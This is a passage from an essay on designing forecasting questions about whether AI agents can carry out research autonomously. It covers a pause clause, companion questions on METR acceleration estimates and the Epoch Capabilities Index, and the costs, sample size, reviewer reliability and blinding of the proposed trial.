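If there is a qualifying pause, a NO becomes void but a YES still stands, because a pause can explain why an agent failed but not why it passed. This clause makes forecasts slightly too high as estimates of what would happen without a pause. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a qualifying pause, and an agent has a 50% chance of passing without a pause and a 10% chance with one. Without the clause, the probability of a YES is 38%. With it, 38% of outcomes end in YES, 35% in NO and 27% in no answer, so forecasters should give a YES a probability of 38/73, or 52%. This is much closer than 38% to the 50% chance of passing without a pause.

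The clause can't remove the problem entirely. Sempere points out that a forecast of high risk may lead people to take measures that reduce it. A question about what would have happened without those measures has no answer. If the forecasts for this trial alarmed governments enough to stop frontier training for a year, nobody would learn in 2028 whether the forecasters had been right.

### Two companion questions

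Sempere recommends covering a vague topic with several overlapping questions, an approach taken from *Future Indices*, a report by the think tank CSET. He warns that this costs more and that very similar questions can be dull to forecast. The two questions below are less dull because they measure different aspects of the trial.

The first is about AI-attributable acceleration: **Will METR publish, by 30 November 2028, a central estimate of at least 2.5 for AI-attributable acceleration at any AI company during 2028?**

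METR's figures for Anthropic in October 2026 imply a value of about 1.6. A threshold of 2.5 is far enough above this that a modest change in method is unlikely to change the answer. If AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, a company's total rate of progress would have to be four times its earlier rate to meet the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) showed that companies and outsiders can read the same evidence differently, so the question must specify whose estimate counts. Forecasters would still have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence, as they did with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

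If METR gets no further access and publishes no such estimate, the question is void. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to embed could be a fallback. Sam McCandlish described them in ETV Bharat as separate from METR's investigation.

The second companion question is cheap: **Will the best score of any public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise at least 1.5 times as fast from December 2026 to November 2028 as it did over the previous two years?**

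Anyone can answer this question in a few minutes from Epoch's website. If Epoch recalculates old scores, the resolver should use the latest version for both periods. The index mostly reflects tasks with checkable answers, so it can't replace the trial. But it will almost certainly produce a result, even if the other two questions don't.

| Trial | Acceleration | Public index | What the answers would suggest |
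|---|---|---|---|
| YES | YES | YES | AI can do whole projects, speeds up AI research a lot, and the gains reach public models |
| YES | YES | NO | AI can do whole projects and speeds up research, but companies hold back their best models or the index misses the gains |
| YES | NO | YES | AI can do whole projects, but public models are improving faster mainly for other reasons, such as more computing power |
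| YES | NO | NO | AI can do whole projects, but it is too expensive, too slow or too little used to change the pace of AI research |
| NO | YES | YES | AI is an extremely useful assistant, but people still supply essential judgement |
| NO | YES | NO | AI speeds up work inside at least one company, but the public sees little of it |
| NO | NO | YES | People, money or computing power are driving faster progress |
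| NO | NO | NO | The sceptics are right so far, unless a pause or a faulty test explains the result |

Forecasters would learn most from the rows where the trial and the acceleration question disagree. YES on the trial and NO on acceleration would count against the view that autonomous research leads quickly to runaway progress. The opposite result would be a stronger version of what METR found at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

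### What is wrong with the question

The test is expensive, at $280,000 before the institute pays its own staff. Ten runs at $10,000 each cost $100,000. The experts also have to write 90 reviews, three for each of 30 papers, which cost another $180,000 at two days per review and $1,000 per day. The total is somewhat more than Epoch spent on its attempts at Erdős problems. Dropping the extra human papers would save $60,000, but each expert would then know that one of only two papers came from an AI.

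Ten questions are also very few. If an agent passed exactly five, a 95% interval for its true success rate would run from about 19% to 81%. The trial can distinguish fairly well between agents with true success rates of 30% and 70%, but it can do little to classify an agent at 50%, and two questions per field can't show whether AI is better at economics than at physics. With 20 questions and a pass mark of ten, an agent with a 30% success rate would pass the trial only 5% of the time, and one with a 70% rate would pass 98% of the time. Using 20 questions would double the cost of runs and reviews to $560,000, and the institute would need twice as many experts.

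Experts differ in taste, too. Kirgis and colleagues note that about half the variation in review scores was subjective in the NeurIPS experiments with two committees. Suppose each expert judges a paper correctly 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is then right about 84% of the time. If 30% of an agent's papers are good, the remaining errors raise its chance of a YES from 15% to 28%, because some bad papers pass. If 70% are good, the errors lower its chance from 95% to 89%. Shared tastes would make the majority less reliable, since a third expert adds little when all three dislike the same style.

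The experts may also recognise the AI's writing, or know the human team's work from a seminar. The institute should ask them to guess which paper the AI wrote, and should publish their guesses. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so if the experts were right 80% of the time, the grading would not really be blind.

The hardest problem to fix is that any pass mark goes out of date quickly. Suppose an agent starts with a 30% success rate and its odds of passing a question double every six months. Its chance of passing at least five of ten questions would rise from 15% to 53% after six months and to 88% after a year. The trial dates have to be fixed in advance, because moving the trial by half a year could change the answer even if two forecasters agreed exactly about the rate of progress.

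A fixed budget also goes out of date. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Terra matched GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. Terra came out less than two months after Astra. By that measure, $10,000 could soon buy what used to cost $100,000. But Terra failed about half of a set of command-line coding tasks, and OpenAI recommends its stronger models for the most complex coding, so prices may fall much more slowly for the kind of work in this trial.

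Changing the budget or the pass mark after the question opens would be unfair to people who have already made forecasts. The institute can instead publish the cost of every run and ask a second question: how many of the ten papers will pass? If agents improve so quickly that five passes seem certain by early 2028, forecasters can still disagree about whether the number will be six or nine.
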